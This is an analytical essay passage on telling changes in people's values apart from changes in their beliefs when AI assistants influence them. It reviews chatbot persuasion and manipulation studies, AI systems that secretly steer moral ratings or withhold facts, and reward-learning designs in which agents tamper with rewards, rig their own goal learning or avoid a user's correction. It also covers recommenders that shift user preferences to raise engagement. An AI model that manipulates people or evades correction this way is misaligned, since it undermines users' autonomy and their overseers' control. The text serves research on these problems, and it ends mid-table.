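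The developer could also pay her for correct answers, to give her a reason to be honest. This works well for facts that someone can check at once, such as what the contract allows. When the question is whether the records will leak, the payment becomes a bet, and we have to assume that money is worth the same to her whether or not they leak, or we face the problem of state-dependent utility again.

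*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) offers a way around that assumption. Besides her real choices, the official ranks imaginary lotteries in which the experimenter states the chance of each combination of state and prize, for instance a 20% chance that the records leak and she gets £100. Because these probabilities are given, her rankings depend only on how much she values each combination. In the example of the tickets, they would show that £100 is worth four times as much to her after a leak. Her real choices gave products of 5 and 5, and dividing these by 25 and 6.25 gives the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. (If she didn't care about the prize at all in one of the states, her choices still couldn't show how likely she thought it was.)

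This method requires her to rank prizes within each state the same way in the imaginary lotteries as in real life. To interpret the result as her beliefs, we also have to assume that she would value money after a real leak as she does when imagining one. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two ways of recovering probabilities, and in one of them the researcher has to start from an arbitrary probability, so the answer isn't unique.

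The developer can avoid measuring the evaluator's beliefs by stipulating the facts. He tells her to assume that A scores 8 on savings and 3 on privacy, and asks for a rating. This works only if she sets her own beliefs aside, which may be hard if the assistant has convinced her that cheap systems are safer than auditors think. She might adjust the privacy score upwards without saying so. The developer should therefore tell her that the score already includes every effect on privacy.

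The stipulations should also cover what the money is for. When the official learned that all the savings go to clinics, the amount of privacy she would give up for a point of savings rose from 0.67 to 1.33, even though her final values hadn't changed. If the developer had told her to assume, both before and after, that half the savings go to clinics, her answer would have stayed at 0.67. If the stipulations leave out such consequences, the developer will mistake a new belief about what savings bring for a new final value. Nobody can list every consequence, so the developer has to assume that the missing ones don't matter much to the official.

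A trade-off task measures the weights themselves. Before the conversation, the official chooses between pairs of imaginary plans with stated scores, some cheaper and others more private, until her choices show how much privacy she would exchange for savings. She repeats the task afterwards with different plans, so she can't repeat her earlier answers. The comparison assumes that she understands the scales the same way and makes the same kinds of mistakes both times. If the conversation left her tired, she might look only at savings because that is easier, and her weights would seem to have changed when only her reasoning had.

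The task also assumes that she had weights to measure. If she had never thought about how to balance savings and privacy, she might have made up her mind during the first task, and the conversation would then seem to have changed weights that she had formed only minutes earlier. Other evaluators could do both tasks and talk to the assistant about something unrelated in between, which would show how much answers drift by themselves. Comparing the two groups gives an average effect, but it can't show whether the official herself would have changed her weights without the assistant, unless the developer assumes that she resembles the people in the other group.

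## What experiments with chatbots have measured

The largest experiments with chatbots haven't used a trade-off task, which would show fairly directly whether a conversation had changed someone's weights. Most of them ask people, before and after a conversation, how strongly they support a policy or how wrong an action is. The answer is a verdict, like the official's score for plan A, so a new belief can change it as easily as a new value.

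### Political opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements of opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points compared with a control group, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.9. About 40% of the immediate effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o.

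To find out what made the models persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gave them one of eight instructions at random. The most basic told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people 2.29 points further than models given the basic instruction. None of the other instructions, which included storytelling and moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of moral concerns the listener already has), gained more than 1.37 points over the basic one. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

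This looks more like a change in beliefs than in values. It fits the theories in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey that explain persuasion by the information in a message. If most of the persuasion comes from factual claims, the accuracy criterion can be applied to most of it, and some of it would fail because the claims were false. Giving the model information about the listener, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average. A model that persuaded mainly by finding the value each person was most ready to act on would probably have gained more from that information.

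But facts can also change how much weight people give to a consideration. A model that lists ten facts about savings and none about privacy may make savings seem more important, much as the news story about disorder made public order seem more important in the Klan experiments. The participants reported only how far they agreed with a political opinion, so their answers can't show how much of the change came from believing the model's claims.

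Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured behaviour as well as opinions. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India gave their view on a question about public policy, finance or health, using a scale from 0 to 100. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read information cards. Afterwards they gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, once by making a commitment in principle and once with money. The model was able to change both what people said they believed and what they did.

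The information cards also favoured one side, so an advantage for the model can't come just from people hearing a one-sided case, although the model could supply facts that weren't on the cards. Spending money shows more reliably than a rating does that a person means what she says, but it doesn't separate beliefs from values any better. Someone who gives money to a campaign may care more about its cause than before, or may only have become more confident that it will succeed.

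In the same study, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. This matters to anyone who hopes to detect bad influence by reading transcripts.

### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines whether chatbots change opinions in a good way. It compares chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing materials, discuss an issue in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree. The organisers record participants' opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues regard deliberative polling as a legitimate way to change someone's mind, and think people can accept it as such without agreeing on which opinions are right.

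In one study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots. About three-quarters discussed a topic from earlier deliberative polls, and the others talked about travel. The polls had covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and rules for chatbots themselves. The chatbots were not instructed to persuade anyone, but 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's answers before and after the conversation differed by an average of 0.94 points for the general political questions and 1.30 for the questions about chatbots.

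Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both groups of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), and people who had talked about travel showed no sign of it. So the content of the discussion probably mattered, and the chatbots moved average opinion in roughly the same direction as deliberation did.

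*DeliberationBench* doesn't show whether beliefs or values changed. It measures how strongly people support or oppose proposals, such as that the government should give every adult $1,000 a month, or that the US should encourage new nuclear plants designed to minimise waste and safety risks. Suppose people in a deliberative poll learn that such plants are safer than they thought, and their average support rises by one point. Suppose also that a chatbot talks to other people about climate change until they care more about emissions, and their average support rises by one point too. The two results would agree, although the poll changed beliefs and the chatbot changed values.

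The polls may also change both beliefs and values. Participants learn facts from the briefing materials, but they also spend hours with strangers who have different concerns, and some may come to share those concerns. Results that match a poll's would then show only that two mixtures of changes had similar average effects.

Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In the deliberative polls, people's opinions moved closer together, with the standard deviation of their answers (a measure of spread) falling by 0.13. After the conversations with chatbots it rose by about 0.1, though this change wasn't significantly different from the change in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. They also warn that a chatbot may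 produce the same average result as a poll in a very different way.

### Moral ratings

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, make a much stronger claim about values. They studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned for a follow-up two weeks later. Each read eight one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For each one, participants rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the behaviour again.

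In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and secretly tried to change the participant's rating. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and chose a direction at random if the rating was 5. In the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

| Scenarios | People | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
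|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The row for strictness includes only 26 people, because the others who returned had not initially rated any of the behaviour they discussed low enough. The abstract says the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the paper's tests found no significant difference between ratings just after the conversation and ratings two weeks later.

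### Whether the ratings would have moved anyway

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way even without persuasion. Someone who usually rates the manager's behaviour a 7 might give it an 8 on a day when she feels stern. If she rates it again later, she will probably give a number closer to 7. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look exactly like successful persuasion.

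The stable average after neutral conversations can't rule this out, since it combines high ratings that would drift down with low ones that would drift up. The paper's overall measure of persuasion has a related weakness. It divides each change by the first rating. For the scenarios that the chatbot discussed, it counts a change as positive if it went in the direction the chatbot pushed. For the others, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative.

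Suppose a person's ratings drift from 8 to 7 and from 3 to 4 for no particular reason. If the chatbot had discussed these scenarios, both changes would count as positive, and the average would be

(1/8 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.23

If the conversations had been neutral, the fall would count against the rise:

(−1/8 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.10

The same random drift therefore produces a higher persuasion score when the chatbot was trying to persuade. After two weeks, the actual averages were 0.158 for the persuasive conversations and 0.030 for the neutral ones, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is drift.

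Teng and colleagues checked for this problem by separating the neutral scenarios whose ratings began above 5 from those below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved in the scenarios where the chatbot tried to persuade people but had stayed about the same in the matching neutral scenarios. The difference was significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008). This is reasonable evidence that the conversations changed ratings during the session, though the p-value for leniency is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

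The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, the neutral ratings that had begun above 5 fell, as we would expect from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two groups narrowed, so some of the chatbot's apparent effect would have happened without it. The paper doesn't report the most useful test, which would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups. For strictness, the comparison between the end of the session and the follow-up wasn't significant (p = 0.12).

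The check doesn't address the possibility that careful thought by itself might make people's ratings less extreme. Whenever the chatbot discussed the bad behaviour, it also tried to change the rating, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of thinking about a case for five minutes. The two would have been easier to separate if the chatbot had pushed some high ratings higher and some low ones lower.

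The sample is also small, and some of the reported effect sizes are inconsistent. For the largest effect at follow-up, the abstract gives a Cohen's d (the size of a difference relative to how much people vary) of 2.069, while the results section gives 2.269. For the overall measure just after the conversations, the paper reports a d of 0.181 and a test statistic of 3.514 from 51 people. The usual formula for repeated measurements of the same people would give a d of 3.514/√51, or about 0.49. These may be simple mistakes, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact effect sizes.

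### Whether the participants' values changed

Even if the chatbot caused the whole change, the participants' values may have stayed the same. The description of the manager leaves out whether anyone put pressure on him and whether the company could reverse the promotion, so participants had to fill in such details. When the chatbot argued for leniency, it was instructed to raise matters such as the person's motives, the pressure they were under, what they hadn't known and whether the consequences were reversible. When it argued for strictness, it was instructed to emphasise foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and how many people were affected.

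Most of these are questions of fact. For example, someone might rate the promotion at 9 if a better candidate lost out and at 2 if nobody else wanted the job. If she thinks there is a 78% chance that a better candidate lost out, her rating is

0.78 × 9 + 0.22 × 2 ≈ 7.5

The chatbot asks whether anyone else had applied. She realises that she doesn't know, and lowers her estimate to 71%:

0.71 × 9 + 0.29 × 2 ≈ 7.0

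This small change of belief produces the same drop as the average participant showed after hearing the case for leniency, though she cares about fairness exactly as much as before. The chatbot's instructions also mentioned the obligations that come with a role and the principle of proportionality, so the chatbot may have changed some people's weights as well. We can't tell from the ratings how much each kind of change contributed.

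Teng and colleagues describe the ratings as measuring foundational values, but participants in the main experiment may have been making up their minds about cases they hadn't considered before. They chose the scenarios because people in a pilot study had found them moderately immoral, which left room for ratings to move in either direction. The people in the pilot were also not very sure of their judgments, with an average confidence between about 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9, depending on the scenario.

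We would expect someone who comes to care more about fairness to judge other cases of favouritism more harshly too. The experiment didn't test this, because participants rated only the eight scenarios from the original session. Their views about punishment offer a partial test. Overall, the chatbot had a modest effect on those views just after the conversation and no significant effect two weeks later, although participants who had heard the case for strictness did want more punishment at that point. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot was meant to change only the immorality ratings, and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate response. That is fair, but it leaves the immorality ratings as the main evidence that values changed.

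Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, from which Teng and colleagues also conclude that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them. But people could easily like a chatbot while noticing that it was arguing for something. Noticing may not protect them much. Teng and colleagues cite a study by Williams-Ceci and others, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. These attitudes also mix beliefs and values.

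### Assigned values and people's own values

One way to study this kind of persuasion is to compare people who are told what to care about with people who use their own values. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that allow this comparison, although its main question was whether a model can plan a conversation around what another person knows and wants.

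In their game, a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. In one version, each proposal can raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all the effects but the target knows only some, so the persuader can win by revealing the right facts and withholding others. If the persuader revealed everything, a target who reasoned perfectly would choose a different proposal. In half of the conditions, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the rest the persuader has to ask or guess.

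Moore and colleagues used three kinds of target. The first was a computer program with fixed values, which changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal score higher. In a second experiment, with 152 participants, human targets received a set of values to act on, such as liking safety, disliking speed and being indifferent to trust, and could earn a bonus for choosing well by those values. In a third experiment, with 79 participants, human targets acted on their own values, which they had reported in a survey beforehand.

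If changing people's values helps a persuader, persuasion should be easier when the targets use their own values rather than assigned ones, and it was somewhat easier. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, succeeded in 58% of games against people with assigned values and 66% against people with their own. Human persuaders succeeded in 35% of games with assigned values and 45% with the targets' own.

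Moore and colleagues also calculated how often the same facts would have persuaded the computer program if it had started with the target's values. The difference between this calculated rate and the actual success rate is the part of persuasion that the facts and starting values don't explain.

| Persuader | Target's values | Persuaded the person | Would have persuaded the program | Difference |
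|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Assigned | 58% | 9% | 49 points |
| o3 | Own | 66% | 12% | 54 points |
| Human | Assigned | 35% | 1% | 34 points |
| Human | Own | 45% | 4% | 41 points |

The difference was nearly as large when people were assigned values as when they used their own. Part of the reason is that when two proposals were tied, the program always kept its original choice, while a person could switch to the one the persuader wanted and do just as well by the assigned values. Judged by those values, people also almost never made a worse choice than the program would have. So persuaders seem to have had ways to win without changing their targets' values. Moore and colleagues think the large difference for people with their own values suggests that persuaders were changing how much their targets cared about each effect, but only the increase over the difference with assigned values, 5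 points for o3 and 7 for humans, is a good candidate for such a change.

The 5-point increase is small, about two games, since only 41 games in which o3 faced people with their own values remained after exclusions. It also came entirely from the games in which o3 could see what the target knew and valued. Its success rate in those games was 94% against people with their own values and 66% against people with assigned ones. In the other games, it was lower against people with their own values (43% versus 51%).

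The survey measured people's values only roughly. Respondents said whether they would like each thing to increase or decrease, and by how much, but Moore and colleagues reduced the answers to liking, disliking or indifference. The official's weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would look the same as her weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because she likes savings and privacy in both cases. A target might therefore disagree with the program because she had always cared much more about one thing than another, whatever the persuader said.

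This seems to have been a real difficulty. When o3 was the persuader and targets used their own values, 72% to 78% of targets made a first choice, before the persuader had said anything, that didn't match the survey's prediction. Moore and colleagues excluded these games. Mismatches were also common with assigned values, at 51% to 56%, so some must have come from confusion about the task. Targets took the survey only before the game, so it couldn't show directly whether their values changed.

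In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Moore and colleagues describe this as an apparent attempt to reframe the target's values, but the argument is about the effects of tight controls. A person who believed it might want looser controls because she cared about safety. The argument would have changed only how much she valued the controls as a means to safety.

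### Ordinary conversations

Experiments can't show how often chatbots influence people's values in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and write summaries of common patterns.

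An example shows the difference between distorted beliefs and distorted value judgments. Someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could instead distort her value judgment by leaving her with an accurate picture of the forest but pressuring her into thinking that economic needs should override protecting it.

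Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such distortions, which they rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusions or makes up information. The potential for distorted value judgments is moderate if the user regularly asks the assistant to decide what is right or wrong, and severe if the user systematically hands over moral judgment, perhaps by saying they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance.

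Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments was less common, appearing in more than one in 10,000. These rates don't show that chatbots distort beliefs more often than values, because the rating for beliefs depends largely on what the assistant says, while the rating for value judgments depends largely on how much the user defers to it. An assistant that gradually made the official care more about savings might get a low rating for value judgments because she never asked it to judge anything for her.

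Some conversations are also hard to sort into one category or the other. In the typical cases, users asked about people in their lives, and Claude called a partner "toxic", "manipulative" or "abusive", or told the user to leave. These are thick words, like "cruel", and Sharma and colleagues accept that a judgment of someone's character can count as either kind of distortion, depending on how close it comes to a question of goodness. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human raters' ratings, but the scale has four levels, so many conversations could still be rated moderate by one and mild by the other.

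Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for example when users acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, often when users sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it because it didn't sound like them. They found no cases of distorted value judgments.

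They warn against concluding that there weren't any. Their method depends on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation, and a user who regrets something may never return to say so. The problem is worse when values really change. After the official's weights have shifted, she thinks plan A is better and has nothing to regret. She would regret the change only if it was incomplete or had worn off.

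Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values. Applying this definition to the official again requires a choice between her old weights and her new ones, and a transcript can't show which to use.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, including distorted value judgments, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training an assistant on these ratings might therefore make it more likely to give moral verdicts. People who ask for a verdict may simply be pleased to get one, so the higher ratings don't show that the assistant changed anyone's values.

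### Outcomes of the studies

| Study | Outcome | Did it isolate a change in values? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with political opinions | No. Beliefs and values both affect agreement. |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Stated beliefs, and commitments in principle and with money | No. Behaviour depends on both beliefs and values. |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Support for policy proposals, compared with deliberative polls | No. The polls may also change both. |
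| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immorality and deserved punishment | No. Beliefs about the missing details could explain the change. |
| Williams-Ceci and others | Attitudes on social issues | Attitudes alone can't do this. |
| Moore and colleagues, assigned values | Choice between three proposals | No. The researchers told people what to value. |
| Moore and colleagues, own values | Choice between three proposals | No. The survey measured values roughly, and only beforehand. |
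| Sharma and colleagues | Potential for distortion, and signs of it in transcripts | No. The ratings mostly recorded how far users deferred to the assistant. |

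## Holding the evaluator's values fixed

A developer can record the official's weights before she talks to the assistant and keep judging plans by those weights, whatever she says afterwards. The assistant then gets no extra reward when she comes to care more about savings. Other proposals use the values she would have had without the assistant, or let the assistant keep learning what she wants through a process it can't steer. Each proposal has to treat some set of values as hers, but the proposals differ in where those values come from.

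### Weights recorded in advance

Suppose a trade-off task before the conversation puts the official's weights at 0.4 for savings and 0.6 for privacy. After the conversation, the developer asks her how well she thinks each plan does on savings and privacy, and applies the old weights to her answers. If the calculated scores differ from the overall scores she gives, he flags the conversation and may train the assistant on the calculated scores instead.

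If the assistant only corrects her mistake about the contractor's copies, her old weights give 5.0 for A and 6.4 for B. She states the same scores, so there is nothing to flag. If the conversation also changes her weights to 0.8 and 0.2, she states 7.0 and 4.8 instead, and the developer can see that something besides her beliefs has changed.

The method is only as accurate as the first measurement of the official's weights. An error of 0.1 in the weight on savings moves A's calculated score by 0.5 points and B's by 0.4, so a developer who trusts his measurements only to within 0.1 has to ignore gaps of that size. But if the official's weights were equal to begin with and the assistant moved the weight on savings from 0.5 to 0.6, she would switch from B, which had led by 6.0 to 5.5, to A, which would now lead by 6.0 to 5.6. The developer would ignore the gap because it falls within his margin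 of error.

Slow changes cause another problem. If the developer replaces his record of the evaluator's weights every week, a drift of 0.02 a week is too small to notice. If he keeps the original record, he will probably notice the drift, because the gap in A's score reaches 0.8 points after eight weeks. But he will also flag every change of mind she has had for good reasons since then.

The conversation may also bring up something that wasn't on the developer's list. Suppose the assistant points out that plan A lets people correct mistakes in their records online, while plan B makes them visit an office. The official has always given this a weight of 0.3, but nobody asked her about it. If A scores 9 on it and B scores 2, her totals become 5.0 + 2.7 = 7.7 for A and 6.4 + 0.6 = 7.0 for B, and she switches to A. The old weights still give 5.0 for A and 6.4 for B, so the developer flags the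 conversation, even though she learned a relevant truth and her values stayed the same. He could add the new feature and ask how much it matters to her, but by then the assistant may have influenced her answer.

He would make a similar mistake if he recorded instrumental values as final. A record of the official's weight on savings would have produced a gap when she learned that all the savings go to clinics, but a record of her weights on clinics and privacy would not.

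### Scoring the future by present values

Systems that plan ahead can use the same idea. Everitt and Hutter describe a design called current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step, the system simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function, even those in which that function has been replaced. Tampering with the later reward function can't directly improve these scores.

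How such a system behaves depends on what it assumes about its own later actions. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a designer wants a system to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the system visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The system can also change the rewards by standing on either of two other squares. An ordinary reinforcement learning system makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both.

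A system that scores the future by its present reward function doesn't do this. But if its plans account for how a corrected reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it would always pursue its present reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

When an evaluator judges an assistant, the reward function depends partly on her values, which might change. So an assistant that protected its present reward function could have a reason to keep the official from changing her mind, for instance by never suggesting that she meet the people whose medical records had leaked.

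The design that ignores later changes avoids this only under certain conditions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the system's own actions. A file on a secure server may come close to this, but a person's values don't. The official's weights affect what she tells her colleagues and which plans the city adopts, so a system could have a reason to change them even while scoring every outcome by her original weights.

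### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding rule in their DR-MDP model the initial-reward objective. It scores every step by the cognitive state that the person started in:

Σₜ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θ₀)

Developers do something similar when they model a user's preferences once and then train a system over long conversations to satisfy the modeled preferences.

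People sometimes ask to be held to their earlier values. For example, a woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Scoring by her initial values would hold her to her resolution. It would also protect Bob, if he started in his natural state.

But Bob might already be a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences. The system would then go on showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, the best policy would be to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. This is lock-in, keeping a person at the values they had when someone measured them, even if they would have changed their mind for good reasons. Measuring again later may not help, since a person whom the system has kept from changing will probably report the same preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe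 a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It might then encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

The initial-reward objective doesn't always leave people's values alone, so accepting lock-in doesn't guarantee that an AI won't change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he did live as a poet, he would come to hate it.

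Under Derek's initial values, the assistant's best policy is to push him into poetry and never stop encouraging him. This changes him into someone who rejects those values and rates each further step at −10. The policy would still be best however low that rating was, because the objective uses only his initial values.

I am only partly convinced by the defense that Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance and that we often admire people who suffer for their art. He had the ambition for a long time without acting on it, which may also be evidence of what he wanted, and the motivation to start came from the assistant.

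### Choosing the values to serve

Under the privileged-reward objective, the developer picks the reward function he thinks is right for that person, which needn't be the first one measured, and the system scores every step by it. That function could be one the person has never had. Carroll and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

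If the developer chooses the values well, there is little to object to, except that serving them might still change the person into someone who doesn't share them, as with the poet. The greater difficulty is choosing well. The developer could try to correct people's answers for bias, but that requires an accurate model of human bias. Or he could put people in conditions where they would answer without bias, but on some philosophical accounts they would have to know everything to do so.

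The informed-judgment criterion also requires a set of values. A developer who supplies them himself is deciding what the evaluator ought to care about, which he was partly trying to avoid by asking people for their judgment.

### Learning that the system can't steer

Instead of recording someone's values once, a developer can let the system keep learning them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what can go wrong when a system learns its goal while pursuing it. The paper imagines a child who can ask one parent which career to take up, and whose goal is settled by that parent's answer. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to someone whose goal is banking. Becoming a doctor is harder, so it is worth only 1 to someone whose goal is medicine.

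If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues call such learning uninfluenceable, meaning that the probability of each goal depends only on what the world is like. The learner's actions only provide evidence about the world.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing whom to ask. This makes the learning riggable, meaning that the learner's behaviour can change which goal it should expect to end up with. A riggable learner may even accept a sure loss. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. The loss is sure because asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor.

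In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Each career is then equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the result in a preferred direction, and the learning is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the goal still depends on whom the child asks, so the learning isn't uninfluenceable.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess program plays white or black, with the goal of a white win if it plays white and a black win if it plays black. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals. Each goal is still as likely as before, but the program now has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

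Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a system must pursue whatever goal someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. It can write an easy goal and put it in the envelope itself. But if it must pursue the goal that person would have written had it never been switched on, writing its own note doesn't help, because the note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

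They tested this on a small grid in which a simulated agent could walk to the mother, the father, some money or a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An ordinary learner adopted the goal named by the first parent it asked, and treated both goals as equally likely if it asked neither. A counterfactual learner adopted the goal it would have heard by walking straight to the mother, and the experimenters counted that goal as correct.

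| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner did | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

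When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner did best by not asking. Taking the money was worth an expected 5 points while the goal was undecided, but would have been worth nothing once a parent had answered.

An assistant that asks the official what she cares about could similarly ask just after reminding her of her principle about taxpayers' money, or just after reminding her of her principle about privacy. If her answers would differ, the assistant can choose her values much as the child chose a career. The counterfactual method would use the answer she would have given under some default, such as a questionnaire without reminders, but the developer has to choose that default. On the grid, the mother's answer was correct only because the experimenters' default policy walked to the mother. If it had walked to the father, his answer would have been correct.

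Uninfluenceable learning also makes it harder for people to intervene. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and Hutter note that a counterfactual learner may also ignore a genuine correction because the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. If the official came to care more about privacy after reading a case the assistant found for her, the assistant would keep using the weights she would have had without reading it.

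Another design treats the user's real values as a hidden fact and everything she says or does as evidence about it. The designer must then specify how her words and actions depend on her values, including after someone has manipulated her. The designer can't learn this from data, because nobody observes the values directly. Everitt and Hutter also warn that a system with a strong incentive to learn what a person wants might get the information by unwelcome means, such as forceful interrogation.

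### The values a person would have had anyway

People change their minds even without AI, and the initial-reward objective does not account for this. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a natural-shifts objective, which weights the ratings from each cognitive state by how likely the person would have been to reach that state without the system, as calculated from the inaction policy.

Suppose that, left to herself, the official would have a 70% chance of keeping her original weights for the next year and a 30% chance of moving to 0.8 for savings and 0.2 for privacy. The assistant would score next year's plans at

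Plan A: 0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 7.0 = 5.6

Plan B: 0.7 × 6.4 + 0.3 × 4.8 = 5.92

and offer her B. Changing her weights wouldn't affect these numbers, because they describe what would have happened without the assistant.

This would also free Bob from lock-in. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist and the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state after one step. The objective therefore scores the first step by the values he holds as a conspiracy theorist and all later steps by his natural values. The best policy is to show him one more conspiracy theory and then stop.

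An objective that scores by the values Derek would have had without the assistant wouldn't help him. He would have kept his ambition and never acted on it, so the assistant would still push him into poetry. To rule this out, Carroll and colleagues propose a constrained objective. It allows only policies that leave the probabilities of all the person's cognitive states exactly as they would have been if the assistant had done nothing. Among these, it picks the one that earns the best ratings from the person at each moment. In most of their examples, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing.

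### A simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to put natural shifts into practice in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users who repeatedly chose one item from a list. After each choice, a user's preferences could shift towards those the user expected future recommendations to satisfy. The researchers represented preferences as directions around a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. They also made users' choices more predictable in two other regions, so that a recommender could gain by moving users there.

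Ideally, natural change would be the change seen in someone who could see all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. No data exist on such people, so the researchers substituted a recommender that showed items at random.

They trained some recommenders only for engagement, which is how well the chosen items matched the user's preferences at that moment. The others, which they called penalised, earned equal reward for matching the user's current preferences, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have had with the random recommender. In each group, one recommender considered only the next choice and another planned ahead.

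| Recommender | Match with current preferences | Match with initial preferences | Match with natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Engagement only, planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
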